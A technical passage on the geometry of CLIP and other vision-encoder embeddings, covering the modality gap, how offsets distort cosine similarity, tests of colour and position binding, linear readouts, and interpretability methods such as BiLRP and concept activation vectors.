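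*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different models align, but rejects the further step to a Platonic reality as unmotivated. It objects, among other things, that Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of convergence as the probability distribution of events in the world. A distribution of events is not a representation, so representations could not converge on it.

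## How CLIP's image and text clouds distort cosine similarity

In CLIP, two unrelated photographs typically have a higher cosine similarity than a photograph and a text that describes it. The average image embedding and the average text embedding both lie far from the origin, which affects every cosine. Gupta and colleagues had to use separate averages for images and texts when mapping one CLIP-type model onto another.

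### Two clouds, both off centre

CLIP rescales its embeddings to length 1, which flattens them onto a sphere. Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, therefore studied the 512-number embeddings that the ViT-B/32 version produces just before this step. They used 5,000 everyday photographs and their captions from the MS-COCO dataset.

CLIP's image embeddings form one cloud and its text embeddings another, and both are hollow. The image embeddings lie at an average distance of 7.59 from their mean, with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so almost none are near the middle. This is common in high dimensions, where hundreds of small variations add up to nearly the same total for every point. Some coordinates vary more than others and many vary together, so each shell is a tilted ellipsoid.

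Neither shell is centred on the origin. The mean image embedding lies 0.94 shell radii from the origin, and the mean text embedding lies 1.03. Most of this offset is in a few coordinates, two of which are enough to separate all MS-COCO images from all captions. CLIP's loss gives no coordinate a special role, so this concentration must come from the network's design or the optimiser.

If embeddings differ from their cloud's average in unrelated directions, two of them have only that average in common. When the average lies r cloud radii from the origin, the mean cosine between embeddings is then r²/(1 + r²), which gives 0.47 for images and 0.51 for texts. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had already measured the same two values on MS-COCO in *Mind the Gap*.

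Liang and colleagues also named the modality gap. They measured it as the distance between the average image and the average text after rescaling, which is 0.82 in CLIP. The square of this distance equals 0.47 + 0.51 minus twice the mean cosine between images and texts, so the mean cosine is about 0.15. The last row of the table comes from *Diversity and Diffusion* by Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), who used a different version of CLIP.

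| Pair | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Two random photographs | 0.47 |
| Two random captions | 0.51 |
| Random photograph and random caption | about 0.15 |
| ImageNet photograph and matching class text | 0.24 |

Choosing the nearest text named 70.1% of the photographs correctly, even though a cosine of 0.24 looks poor, because all the candidates were texts and the gap lowered all their scores. The gap matters in a search through photographs and captions together, where a photograph used as the query would usually bring up unrelated photographs before its own caption.

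### How an offset changes cosines

If the dog, the cat and the truck on the circle are all offset by 2 along a third axis, perpendicular to the circle, the cosine c between any two of them becomes (c + 4)/5. The pairs stay in the same order of similarity, but a rule that counts images as similar when their cosine is above 0.7 would now accept all three pairs.

| Change to the embeddings | Dog, cat | Cat, truck | Dog, truck |
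|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Shared component of length 2 added | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Average of the three subtracted | 0.85 | −0.94 | −0.98 |
| (0.9, 0.3) subtracted | −0.91 | 0.67 | −0.92 |

Subtracting the shared component would restore the original cosines. But in practice one has to estimate the centre from a collection of images, and the estimate includes whatever those images have in common. The last two rows start from the original circle and subtract two different centres. A collection of 68% dogs, 28% cats and 4% trucks has an average close to (0.9, 0.3). Subtracting that centre makes the cat and the truck the closest pair.

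After centring, cosine similarity measures whether two images differ from the typical image in the same direction. If most of the images show dogs, the cat and the truck both differ from the typical image in the same direction, away from the dogs.

### Why images and texts separate

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the random weights that training starts with. An untrained network places its outputs in a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, for example, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings is 0.99. Each set of random weights produces a different cone, so the embeddings from CLIP's two encoders start apart. Training then keeps them apart. When Liang and colleagues moved the trained image and text embeddings towards each other, the loss rose.

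Their retraining experiment shows that the starting weights are only part of the cause of the gap. A CLIP model trained from scratch on MS-COCO began with a gap of 1.19 and ended with 1.30. For a second model, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which cut the starting gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75.

A gap between the image and text clouds can persist partly because it raises the training loss so little. Suppose the space has one unused coordinate, and every image gets the value s there and every text gets −s. After rescaling to length 1, an image-text cosine c becomes (c − s²)/(1 + s²). The InfoNCE loss depends only on differences between cosines, divided by the temperature τ, so the subtracted s² cancels, and a lower τ can offset the division by 1 + s².

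With s = 0.5, the unused coordinate alone separates the clouds by 0.89, slightly more than CLIP's gap. A match's cosine drops from 0.30 to 0.04, and a non-match's drops from 0.25 to 0. At τ = 0.01, the match's probability falls from 99.3% to 98.2%, and lowering τ to 0.008 restores it.

Such a gap acts like a higher temperature, making the model's predictions less certain. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that CLIP's gap arises from uncertainty in the data. A photograph contains far more than its caption mentions, and the image alone doesn't determine which parts the caption will cover. Matching images and captions therefore can't align perfectly, and training reduces the loss further by pushing images away from the captions of other images.

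To test this, Schrodi and colleagues varied the colour, size, thickness and other properties of handwritten digits, and changed how many of these properties the captions listed. The gap shrank as the captions listed more. When the captions listed every property, training closed even a large starting gap, which Liang and colleagues' explanation doesn't predict. On a dataset of 12 million web images, removing half or three-quarters of each caption widened the gap.

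In another experiment, Schrodi and colleagues took a model trained on full captions and continued training it on shortened ones. The gap grew more when they held the temperature fixed, as one would expect if the model can express the same uncertainty through either the gap or the temperature.

*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training itself rather than to causes proposed earlier, such as image and text embeddings starting in separate cones. It reports that a gap remains in an idealised set-up without those causes. But according to Cai and colleagues, a later analysis, *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), finds that the best possible arrangement closes the gap unless images and texts have collapsed into different flat slices of the space.

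In Cai and colleagues' own theory, both the loss and the data affect whether the two clouds coincide. The loss for placing an image at a point includes the logarithm of the density of texts there, so regions crowded with texts repel images in general, even though each image is attracted to its own text. The clouds can coincide only if images predict texts and texts predict images in compatible ways.

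Cai and colleagues tested this on MS-COCO by replacing some captions with captions from other images showing the same category of object. The more captions they replaced, the wider the gap became and the worse the models matched images with captions. This supports Schrodi and colleagues' view that the gap depends on how much a caption reveals about its image. Researchers still disagree about whether perfect captions would eliminate the gap, but both sides would expect one in CLIP, because web captions are never perfect.

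### Common subjects lie nearer the average

A uniform offset changes the scale of cosines within a cloud but not their order. In CLIP, however, some embeddings point much more closely towards their cloud's average than others do. Levi and Gilboa call an embedding's mean cosine with all the others its conformity. Computing it directly for every image takes a cosine for every pair, but there is a shortcut. For embeddings of length 1, the mean of the dot products with v is the dot product of v with the average embedding m, so

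C(v) ≈ ‖m‖ cos(v, m)

The two sides differ only because conformity leaves out v's cosine with itself. Levi and Gilboa use the embeddings before rescaling. The shortcut is approximate there, but it works well because the shell is thin. They report a correlation of 0.9998 between conformity and the cosine with the average, for both images and texts. This correlation follows almost entirely from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence about what CLIP has learned.

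In MS-COCO, photographs with high conformity show ordinary scenes that could be almost anywhere, while those with low conformity often show distinctive people or objects. Levi and Gilboa explain this by false negatives, which are inputs that training treats as non-matches although they fit. The caption "a man on a surfboard" may suit several photographs in a batch, but only one counts as its match. A confident choice among them would often be wrong, and the loss penalises confident errors heavily. An embedding that points mostly towards the average has little length left for anything specific, so its cosines with the candidates differ less and the model's choice is less confident.

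To test this, Levi and Gilboa shifted the whole image cloud towards or away from the origin and recomputed the loss. Moving it towards the origin lowered the loss for images that CLIP had matched correctly and raised it for the others. The total loss was lowest near the cloud's trained position. This fits the hedging explanation, but a trained model should be near a minimum of its loss whatever caused the offset. Levi and Gilboa also define "common" by conformity instead of counting subjects in the training data, so they have not directly shown that frequent subjects lie nearer the average.

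They extend the argument to the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image and text clouds. An ordinary photograph may have an unusual caption, so the image should lie near the average of its cloud and the text far from the average of its own, which separate clouds allow.

Because images differ in conformity, pairs of photographs have different baseline cosines. A pair's baseline is the part of its cosine that comes from the average direction, and it equals the product of the two images' cosines with that direction. Suppose two ordinary beach scenes each have a cosine of 0.8 with the average, and two unusual photographs each have 0.55. The baselines are 0.64 and 0.30. If both pairs have a measured cosine of 0.6, the beach scenes are slightly less alike than expected from their baseline, while the unusual photographs have a lot in common.

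### Whether cosine values are arbitrary

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) describes a more general problem, which is that the cosine between two embeddings can change even when the model's predictions don't. It studies recommender systems that learn an embedding for every user and every item, and use the dot product of the two to predict whether the user will choose the item. Suppose two items have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. If we triple the first coordinate of every item and divide the first coordinate of every user by three, all the predictions stay the same, but the cosine between the items becomes 0.8. If we instead divide the items' first coordinates by three and triple the users', it becomes −0.8.

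This freedom exists when training penalises only the size of the products, and penalising users and items separately removes it. Steck and colleagues prove their results only for linear models, but they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks. One remedy they suggest is to train on cosine similarity, as SimCLR and CLIP do.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) develops this reply. If training requires every embedding to have length 1, the coordinates can't be stretched arbitrarily, because that would generally change the lengths. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed their angles. Bouhsine names SimCLR and CLIP as methods that avoid the problem.

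For SimCLR, the reply to Steck and colleagues' warning covers only z, the projection head's output. The warning still applies to h, the encoder output that most people use as the embedding, because the projection head can undo a stretch of h.

CLIP avoids arbitrary stretching, but images and texts can still shift apart along the unused coordinate. Setting it to s for images and −s for texts doesn't change the loss if τ adjusts, though every image-image cosine c becomes (c + s²)/(1 + s²). With s = 2, this gives the change from 0.94, 0.34 and 0 to 0.99, 0.87 and 0.80. CLIP-type training usually caps 1/τ at 100, which limits how far the cosines can shift without raising the loss. The shift preserves which of two image pairs is more similar, but a value such as 0.8 can mean different things in different models.

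### Centring, whitening and closing the gap

One remedy is to subtract each cloud's average from its embeddings, or to shift the clouds towards each other, and then rescale the embeddings to length 1. Liang and colleagues moved the clouds closer together and farther apart by various amounts and measured how well CLIP's ViT-B/16 version then classified images by comparing them with texts.

| Task | Original | Best shift | Gap at best shift |
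|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 90.8% | wider |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 67.4% | narrower |
| Satellite images | 54.1% | 56.5% | narrower |
| House numbers | 53.9% | 54.0% | wider |
| Hateful memes | 58.0% | 58.1% | wider |

Most of the gains are below one percentage point, and picking the best of many shifts would produce some gain by chance. The best direction also varies by task. In a test on photographs of faces, widening the gap to 0.97 reduced how often CLIP assigned offensive labels, such as "criminal", to people in each of the dataset's seven racial groups.

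Removing the gap should have only a small effect on accuracy. If the gap were perfectly uniform, removing it would leave the order of the texts unchanged for every image, so accuracy would stay the same. Schrodi and colleagues likewise found that a simple shift closes the gap without improving performance. When they instead set the coordinates that separate images from texts to zero, accuracy dropped sharply, because these coordinates are also among the largest. Accuracy recovered only partly as they removed more coordinates.

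Schrodi and colleagues suggest that shifting fails because images and texts have different neighbours. They ranked each class's neighbours once by image averages and once by text embeddings, then measured the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. For CLIP, the share was 34% on CIFAR-10 but about 50% on CIFAR-100 and three sets of 100 ImageNet classes, which is what unrelated rankings would give. This result is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that CLIP's images and texts both follow WordNet's tree, so the 50% figure needs checking.

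Comparing models doesn't settle whether the gap is harmful. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 image-text models and found that those with wider gaps performed slightly better, but model size and training data had stronger effects. After they controlled for such factors, narrower gaps went with better performance. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) examines another side effect: correcting the gap can change how often CLIP predicts each class. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap has no single consequence or remedy across tasks.

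Whitening centres the embeddings and also equalises their variation in every direction, which turns the ellipsoid into a sphere. In the example where dirt moves every image by (0, 10) and changing a dog to a truck moves it by (1, 0), suppose there are equal numbers of clean dogs, dirty dogs, clean trucks and dirty trucks. Whitening then makes the two changes equally long, so a dirty dog is as far from a dirty truck as from a clean dog. Dirt no longer dominates, but whitening can't give more weight to the difference between dogs and trucks, because it doesn't use any information about which difference matters. It can also magnify directions that contain mostly noise.

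Levi and Gilboa whitened both of CLIP's clouds and found that the embeddings still formed shells, but they reported no effect on any task. Muttenthaler and colleagues' gLocal transform did improve results. Unlike whitening, it learned from human judgments which directions to strengthen.

### Training on distance instead

Chou and Alam (2024), in *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*, replace cosine similarity with negative squared distance in the loss. Their Euclidean CLIP also doesn't rescale embeddings to length 1. In principle, this removes one of the distortions. Setting an unused coordinate to s for every image and −s for every text adds 4s² to every image-text squared distance. This constant cancels in InfoNCE, and the distances between images stay the same. Distances also don't depend on the choice of centre.

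With the ViT-B/16 design and the same training data, Euclidean CLIP reached 35.2% on ImageNet without using its labels, against 34.7% for ordinary CLIP. Its average over 38 datasets was 35.8%, against 34.9%. However, it had an extra loss term that pushes texts towards the origin and images away from it. Without that term, a smaller version scored 27.7% on ImageNet, against 27.9% for the matching CLIP. Distance alone therefore seems to work about as well as cosine, though CLIP did better in still smaller training runs.

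Chou and Alam also report that images and texts don't separate spontaneously in Euclidean CLIP. Their evidence is that, without the additional term, images and texts lie at similar distances from the origin. But two clouds on opposite sides of the origin would also lie at similar distances from it. In ordinary CLIP, images and texts lie at similar distances from their joint average despite the gap between them. Chou and Alam evaluated classification and image-text search, so it remains untested whether distances between images in their model match human judgments better than CLIP's cosines do.

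## Controlled scenes that test what position leaves out

Cosine similarity and distance both compare whole embeddings, so neither can distinguish two scenes that an encoder places at the same point. An encoder is most likely to do this when the scenes are built from the same parts, such as a red square beside a blue circle and a blue square beside a red circle. Telling them apart requires binding, a record of which colour belongs to which shape.

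Suppose an encoder has one vector for each colour and each shape, and adds up the vectors for whatever is in the picture. A scene with a red square and a blue circle then has the same embedding as one with a blue square and a red circle, because both are red + blue + square + circle. The two scenes can also share an embedding if the encoder has a vector for each whole object and adds those. In the parallelogram used earlier, the blue circle is at (1, 1), the red circle at (4, 2), the blue square at (2, 4) and the red square at (5, 5), so both scenes add up to (6, 6). In the trapezium, where the red square is at (8, 6), the sums are (9, 7) and (6, 6). The difference between the sums is always the colour change for squares minus the colour change for circles. So if scenes are sums of their objects, the embedding records which colour goes with which shape only when those two changes differ,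 and the displacement claim is then false.

A single coordinate that isn't additive in colour and shape can separate a scene with a red square and a blue circle from one with a blue square and a red circle, even if all the other coordinates are additive. If red and square count as 1 and blue and circle as −1, this coordinate can be the product of each object's colour and shape values, summed over the scene. The first scene then gets 1 + 1 = 2, and the second gets −1 − 1 = −2.

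### Matching shapes by position

Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, tested whether 26 encoders capture which shape is on which side. Each of the 500 trials starts with a picture of two coloured shapes, such as a red square on the left and a green circle on the right. The encoder's answer is whichever of four other pictures has the highest cosine similarity to the first in its embedding space. The correct picture shows the same shapes in the same places but in new colours. Two of the wrong ones swap the shapes, and the third repeats the left-hand shape on both sides. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

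| Encoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 44.6% |
| VICReg | 43.6% |
| SwAV | 34.0% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | 30.2% |
| MoCo v3 | 22.4% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 13.8% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 13.0% |

Chung and Kim did not test SimCLR. MoCo v3 also uses contrastive training, but it is a vision transformer, so its score can't be used as an estimate for a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR.

An encoder could beat the 25% baseline without registering where the shapes are. If it registered only which shapes are present, it could rule out the picture with the repeated shape and guess among the other three, scoring 33%. SwAV's 34% is therefore no evidence that its distances reflect position. Only Barlow Twins and VICReg are clearly above 33%.

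How evenly an encoder spreads its embeddings hardly predicted its accuracy. Isotropy, the share of variance outside the single largest direction, had a correlation of 0.11 with accuracy, and a measure of how many directions the embeddings use had a correlation of 0.10. This makes sense because swapping two images' embeddings changes which image each position represents but not the overall spread.

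Sensitivity to small changes in the input was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.69. Chung and Kim estimate how strongly the embedding responds to changes of the image in different directions, and call these strengths σ. They then compute

(Σσ)² / Σσ²

which is 4 for four equal strengths and close to 1 if one strength dwarfs the rest. A high value means that many different changes to the image leave a mark on the embedding.

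The three ResNet-50s in the study (Barlow Twins, VICReg and SwAV) have both the highest sensitivity and the highest accuracy. Without them, the correlation in the published scores is only about 0.46, so part of the link may come from the type of network. The type of network can't explain the whole link, since the sensitivity of untrained copies did not predict accuracy. Among 13 versions of CLIP, sensitivity also correlated at 0.69 with accuracy at choosing the right caption for a photograph over a subtly wrong one.

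### What a score below chance means

CLIP's 13% is well below chance, though Chung and Kim describe it as near chance. Random guessing on 500 trials would score within four points of 25% about 95% of the time. An encoder with no relevant information would score in that range, so something in CLIP's embeddings systematically biases the results toward the wrong pictures.

Colour is a plausible cause. The published procedure keeps the first picture's colours out of the correct answer, but it gives no such rule for the wrong ones. A wrong picture could show a red circle on the left and a green square on the right, which matches the original colours on both sides. An encoder that gives colour enough weight would place that picture nearer the original than the correct answer. CLIP's training never alters colours, whereas Barlow Twins, VICReg and SwAV learn from copies with distorted colours.

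A second test by Chung and Kim fits this explanation. They tested whether cosine distance can be used to identify pairs of pictures with the same shapes in the same places when the colours differ. CLIP scored 50%, the same as guessing. Five encoders, including Barlow Twins and MoCo v3, reached 75%, the highest score. About half of the pairs were the same, a quarter had swapped shapes and a quarter had a changed shape. An encoder that detected every changed shape but no swaps would also score 75%, so even the top score doesn't require any sensitivity to position.

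### An argument that no cosine space can do everything

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem lies in the geometry itself. They consider any space in which images and texts have embeddings of length 1 and cosine measures how well they match. In a simplified world with a limited set of objects, they ask for four things:

| Subject | Main conditions |
|---|---|
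| Objects | A picture of a dog and a cat scores higher with "dog" than with "truck". Changing an object's colour moves a picture less than changing the object. |
| Attributes | A red car scores higher with "red" than a black car does. Scenes with swapped colours have different embeddings. |
| Relations | Moving the objects changes the embedding. Pictures that share a relation are closer than pictures that don't. |
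| Negation | "Not a dog" is less similar to "dog" than to any other text. "Not a dog" and "not a cat" are more similar than "dog" and "cat". |

Kang and colleagues set out to prove that a space meeting the conditions for objects cannot meet those for attributes, relations or negation.

For a picture of two objects x and y, the first row asks only that both outscore every absent object. Kang and colleagues replace this with a search for the best position, the one that maximises the picture's cosines with x and y minus its cosines with all other objects. If the embeddings of all the objects roughly cancel out, the best position is

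i(x, y) = (i(x) + i(y)) / ‖i(x) + i(y)‖

where i(x) is the embedding of a picture of x alone. They then treat making an object red as adding the same vector, whatever the object. The red square with the blue circle and the blue square with the red circle now have the same sum, so the space can't tell them apart.

The proof depends on replacing an inequality that many positions satisfy with a maximum that only one position reaches. Suppose we take the two scenes' shared position and add the earlier product coordinate, scaled to 0.1 for one scene and −0.1 for the other. After rescaling to length 1, the scenes have a cosine of 0.98. Their scores with single objects all shrink by the same half a per cent, so present objects still outscore absent ones. If the captions have the same extra coordinate, each scene scores 1 with its own caption and 0.98 with the swapped one.

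*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in general. Lo requires that each image score higher with its own caption than with the caption of any different scene, by a fixed margin, and higher with objects it contains than with objects it lacks. Both requirements can hold at once, in as few as 2k dimensions for scenes of k objects. Any proof of impossibility must therefore make a further assumption. Lo's result covers binding but not relations or negation.

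The argument about negation has a similar gap. Kang and colleagues derive that the best position for "not a dog" is exactly opposite the dog pictures. By the same reasoning, "not a cat" belongs opposite the cat pictures, so the two negations are as similar as "dog" and "cat" are, which breaks the last condition. But suppose "dog" and "cat" are at right angles, and all negated texts share a direction n at right angles to both. If "not a dog" is 0.8n − 0.6dog and "not a cat" is 0.8n − 0.6cat, then "not a dog" has a cosine of −0.6 with "dog", 0 with "cat" and 0.64 with "not a cat", as the conditions require. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) investigates whether CLIP already has a direction for negation.

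One could also represent "not a dog" as a region instead of a single point. *SpaceVLM* (2025) observes that images of one concept form a tight cluster, so a cosine threshold can separate them from everything else. For relations, separate directions for "square on the left" and "square on the right" would avoid the contradiction that Kang and colleagues derive.

Their argument shows only that an embedding space can't record binding if it represents scenes as exact sums of objects and objects as exact sums of parts. It doesn't establish whether CLIP's space has this structure.

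Kang and colleagues conclude that further processing of CLIP's embeddings can't help, because it can't separate scenes that have the same embedding. They instead compare every patch of the image with every word of the text and train a small network to score the resulting table. This raised accuracy from 30.5% to 63.7% on What's Up, a set of photographs used to test whether a model can tell where one object is relative to another. Chance accuracy is 25%.

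### What a trained readout recovers

CLIP's embeddings do keep the scenes apart. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, used rendered scenes of two different shapes, each in one of eight colours. For each shape, they trained a linear probe to predict its colour. On object combinations absent from training, the probes were 96% accurate on image embeddings and 100% on text embeddings.

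Random guessing among eight colours would be right 12% of the time. A fairer baseline is a probe given only the colours present, without information about which object has which, and it would be right about 56% of the time. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders only to identify the colours present, and probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for texts. The margin over this control is large for images and smaller for texts.

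Plain cosine makes little use of the information. When choosing between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, CLIP was right 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Koishigarina and colleagues then left both encoders unchanged and replaced the score f(x)·g(y) for image x and text y with

f(x)·A g(y)

where A is a matrix trained on true pairs and swapped captions. Accuracy rose to 95%.

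Suppose image embeddings record the pairing as ±0.1 in their fifth coordinate and have zero in their sixth, while text embeddings record it as ±0.1 in their sixth and have zero in their fifth. A probe can recover the pairing perfectly from either kind of embedding, but the pairing doesn't affect the cosine between them, because each ±0.1 is multiplied by zero. A matrix that moves the text embedding's sixth coordinate to the fifth causes the two values to be multiplied together, and it can also scale them up.

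This explains how the same model can score 96% with a probe and 13% in Chung and Kim's test, which used plain cosines and no trained readout. The tests also differ in that one concerns colour and the other position. The repair doesn't make distances between images more reliable, because A changes only the text embeddings. Two photographs that lie close together in CLIP may still differ in which object has which colour.

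Some scores below chance have a simpler explanation. In Kang and colleagues' results, CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 20.2% on CLEVR-bind, where guessing gives 25%. Each caption in that test describes a single object. Koishigarina and colleagues point out that for a picture of a yellow sphere and a red cube, the wrong caption "yellow cube" includes something from both objects, while "yellow sphere" leaves out the cube. A model that only counts matching concepts across the whole scene could score the wrong caption higher.

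When a pair such as "brown cube" was missing from the training scenes, the linear map's accuracy on the held-out objects was 1.3%, and retraining all of CLIP did no better. A map trained on captions of everyday photographs lowered CLIP's caption-based accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 46%. The score on What's Up stayed at 31% until the training included spatial examples, then rose to 54%.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, suggest why unseen objects are so hard. They average the embeddings of all scenes that contain a given object, then approximate each scene by adding the averages for its two objects. In scenes of coloured animals, these sums account for 75% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings, compared with 47% for a random baseline. When they subtract one object's average from a scene's embedding and add another's, probes usually classify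 the result as the scene with the second object in place of the first.

So CLIP's embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of its objects' embeddings, as Kang and colleagues assume. But the object embeddings are not close enough to simple sums of colour and shape for the scene to lose track of which colour goes with which shape. A small network couldn't learn CLIP's rule for combining a colour and a shape into an object, apparently because the rule varies from one combination to the next. If so, the image and text encoders have no simple rule in common, and their embeddings of unseen objects may not match. Small models that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch did bind unseen combinations once the training data covered enough others. These models' embeddings combined concepts by multiplication, as the product coordinate does.

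### How training can teach left and right

CLIP's loss gives the model little reason to learn binding. Random web captions rarely have the true caption's words in swapped roles, and the model can reject any other non-match by checking which concepts appear. Lo calculates the benefit of binding in a simplified loss with one non-match per image. If one non-match in 10,000 has the same words as the true caption, binding can lower the loss by at most about 0.00007, plus a term that is tiny when other captions are easy to reject. Always preferring the swapped caption would barely raise the loss, so training does little to prevent scores below chance.

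The linear map provides some evidence for this account. The rendered scenes have only 192 combinations, so ordinary batches often contain swapped captions by chance, and the map worked just as well without added ones. With captions of everyday photographs, leaving out the added swapped captions cut accuracy on a test of relations from 82% to 59%.

In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained small image and text transformers with CLIP's loss on scenes where order matters constantly. Each image is a row of ten pixels, each object is a single numbered pixel, and the captions have the form "3 is on the left of 7". In a typical run, 15 of the 20 objects appeared in pairs, in both orders, and the other five appeared only alone.

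The models learned to pick the right caption for images of unseen object pairs from all the captions in the dataset. Accuracy depended mainly on how many different objects appeared in training pairs. Showing each pair in more positions made little difference. In a version with small two-dimensional images, accuracy on unseen pairs was 98%. The cosine between single embeddings can therefore represent objects and a spatial relation together, at least in this small setting.

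Yamamoto and colleagues also found how the models distinguish the left-right order of two objects. A transformer builds its embedding by giving some parts of the input more weight, called attention, than others. In a simplified one-layer model, some units gave more attention to the object further right, and others to the object further left. This slope in attention came mostly from an interaction between a pixel's content and its position. When they removed that interaction from the trained model, accuracy fell to about 50%. The model still recognised the two objects but not their order.

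Web captions provide much weaker training in left and right. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), models do worse on these than on "on" and "under", and caption writers tend to prefer phrases such as "next to", which don't depend on the viewpoint. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) notes that in What's Up, the position of the one object that moves is enough to determine the caption. A probe for relations can therefore succeed there without linking two objects to their places.

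SimCLR's training discourages z from distinguishing left from right. When a random flip of one copy moves a square from the left of a circle to its right, training still pulls the two copies' z's together. Flips don't discourage binding of colour to shape, because a red square and a blue circle keep their colours when flipped. The encoder's output h might still record left and right. Barlow Twins, which also trains with flips, scored highest of all 26 encoders at matching shapes by position.

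## What structured embeddings offer interpretability

Someone who wants to know why a classifier built on CLIP calls a photograph a truck can use the arrangement of embeddings in three ways. First, they can look at the photograph's nearest neighbours to see what those images show, which relies on the distance claim. Second, they can find a direction that stands for a property, such as "striped", and check whether moving an embedding along it changes the classifier's answer. This works only if the direction means much the same for every image, which the tests of direction consistency support only in part. Third, they can rewrite the embedding as a short weighted list of concepts, such as "truck", "road" and "logo", which relies on additive decomposition and on only a few concepts mattering for any one image.

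All three can produce explanations that are easy to read, but these may still be wrong about what the classifier responds to.

### What two neighbours have in common

Two images of garbage trucks may have nearby embeddings because both show garbage trucks or because both contain the same logo, and cosine similarity doesn't distinguish between these reasons. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) separates them with BiLRP, which divides the similarity of two embeddings among pairs of features, one from each image. This indicates which parts of the images produce the similarity.

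Kauffmann and colleagues applied it to CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. For two pictures of garbage trucks, the similarity in CLIP came largely from a logo in the lower left corner of both, while in SimCLR and Barlow Twins it came from the trucks. For pictures of fish, the similarity in all three models came from the people and hardly at all from the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that a person in the middle of a photograph remains in most random crops, so the person is enough to match two altered copies. In CLIP, text and faces often help to match a picture with its caption.

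Linear classifiers trained on these embeddings had the same weaknesses. When Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo to every truck picture, the accuracy of CLIP's classifier at naming eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. When they tested classifiers on 16 kinds of fish, using only pictures that contained people and rebalancing the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. The fish test is weaker evidence, because pictures with people may be harder for other reasons. However, a network trained on labels generally coped better with the same changes.

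In PubMedCLIP, a CLIP-type model for medical images, X-rays of COVID-19 patients lay near each other, but BiLRP traced this similarity to text printed on the scans. Checking that neighbours belong to the same class would not have exposed the problem. A classifier built on the embeddings had an overall accuracy of 88.6%, but among scans from the more varied of its two sources, it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19.

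### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced a way to define a direction for a concept using examples. To define "striped", researchers collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, run both through the network, and train a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets by their activations at a chosen layer. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

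Suppose the rest of the network turns the numbers a at that layer into a score h(a) for "zebra". The sensitivity of that score to stripes is

S = ∇h(a)·v

where ∇h(a) is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. S is therefore the rate at which the zebra score rises as a moves along v. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

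Any two sets of pictures give some vector, even if the "concept" set is random. Kim and colleagues therefore typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5.

They also tested the method in a case where they could check what a network relied on. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with captions written across them, and varied how often the captions were right. They then removed the captions, which should make a network that relied on them do badly. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but some relied more on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched this pattern. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the answer, identified the more important cue only 52% of the time,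 about as often as they would by guessing.

For a linear classifier on CLIP or SimCLR embeddings, the class score of an embedding a is h(a) = w·a + b, and its gradient is w for every picture. TCAV measures a picture's sensitivity S to a concept as the dot product of this gradient with the concept vector v, so S is always w·v. The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures with positive S, so it can only be 0 or 1. If v is nearly perpendicular to w, changing a few of the example pictures used to find v can switch the score between 0 and 1. *α-TCAV* (2026) identifies this all-or-nothing count as a source of large variance in the original score. The size of w·v is more informative here.

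A concept activation vector also doesn't have to point in the direction an image's embedding moves when the property changes. In the earlier example, dirt moves a carpet by (2, 5) and a kitchen by (2, −5). The vector (1, 0) separates clean from dirty perfectly, but neither object moves in that direction. Testing a classifier along (1, 0) would therefore measure its response to embeddings that may not belong to any real carpet or kitchen.

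The examples used to build a concept's vector can add other properties to it too. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the example pictures contained suits and ties. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes this kind of entanglement between concepts. It also finds that a concept's vectors can have different effects in different layers and can depend on where the concept appears in the picture.

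### Rewriting a CLIP embedding in words

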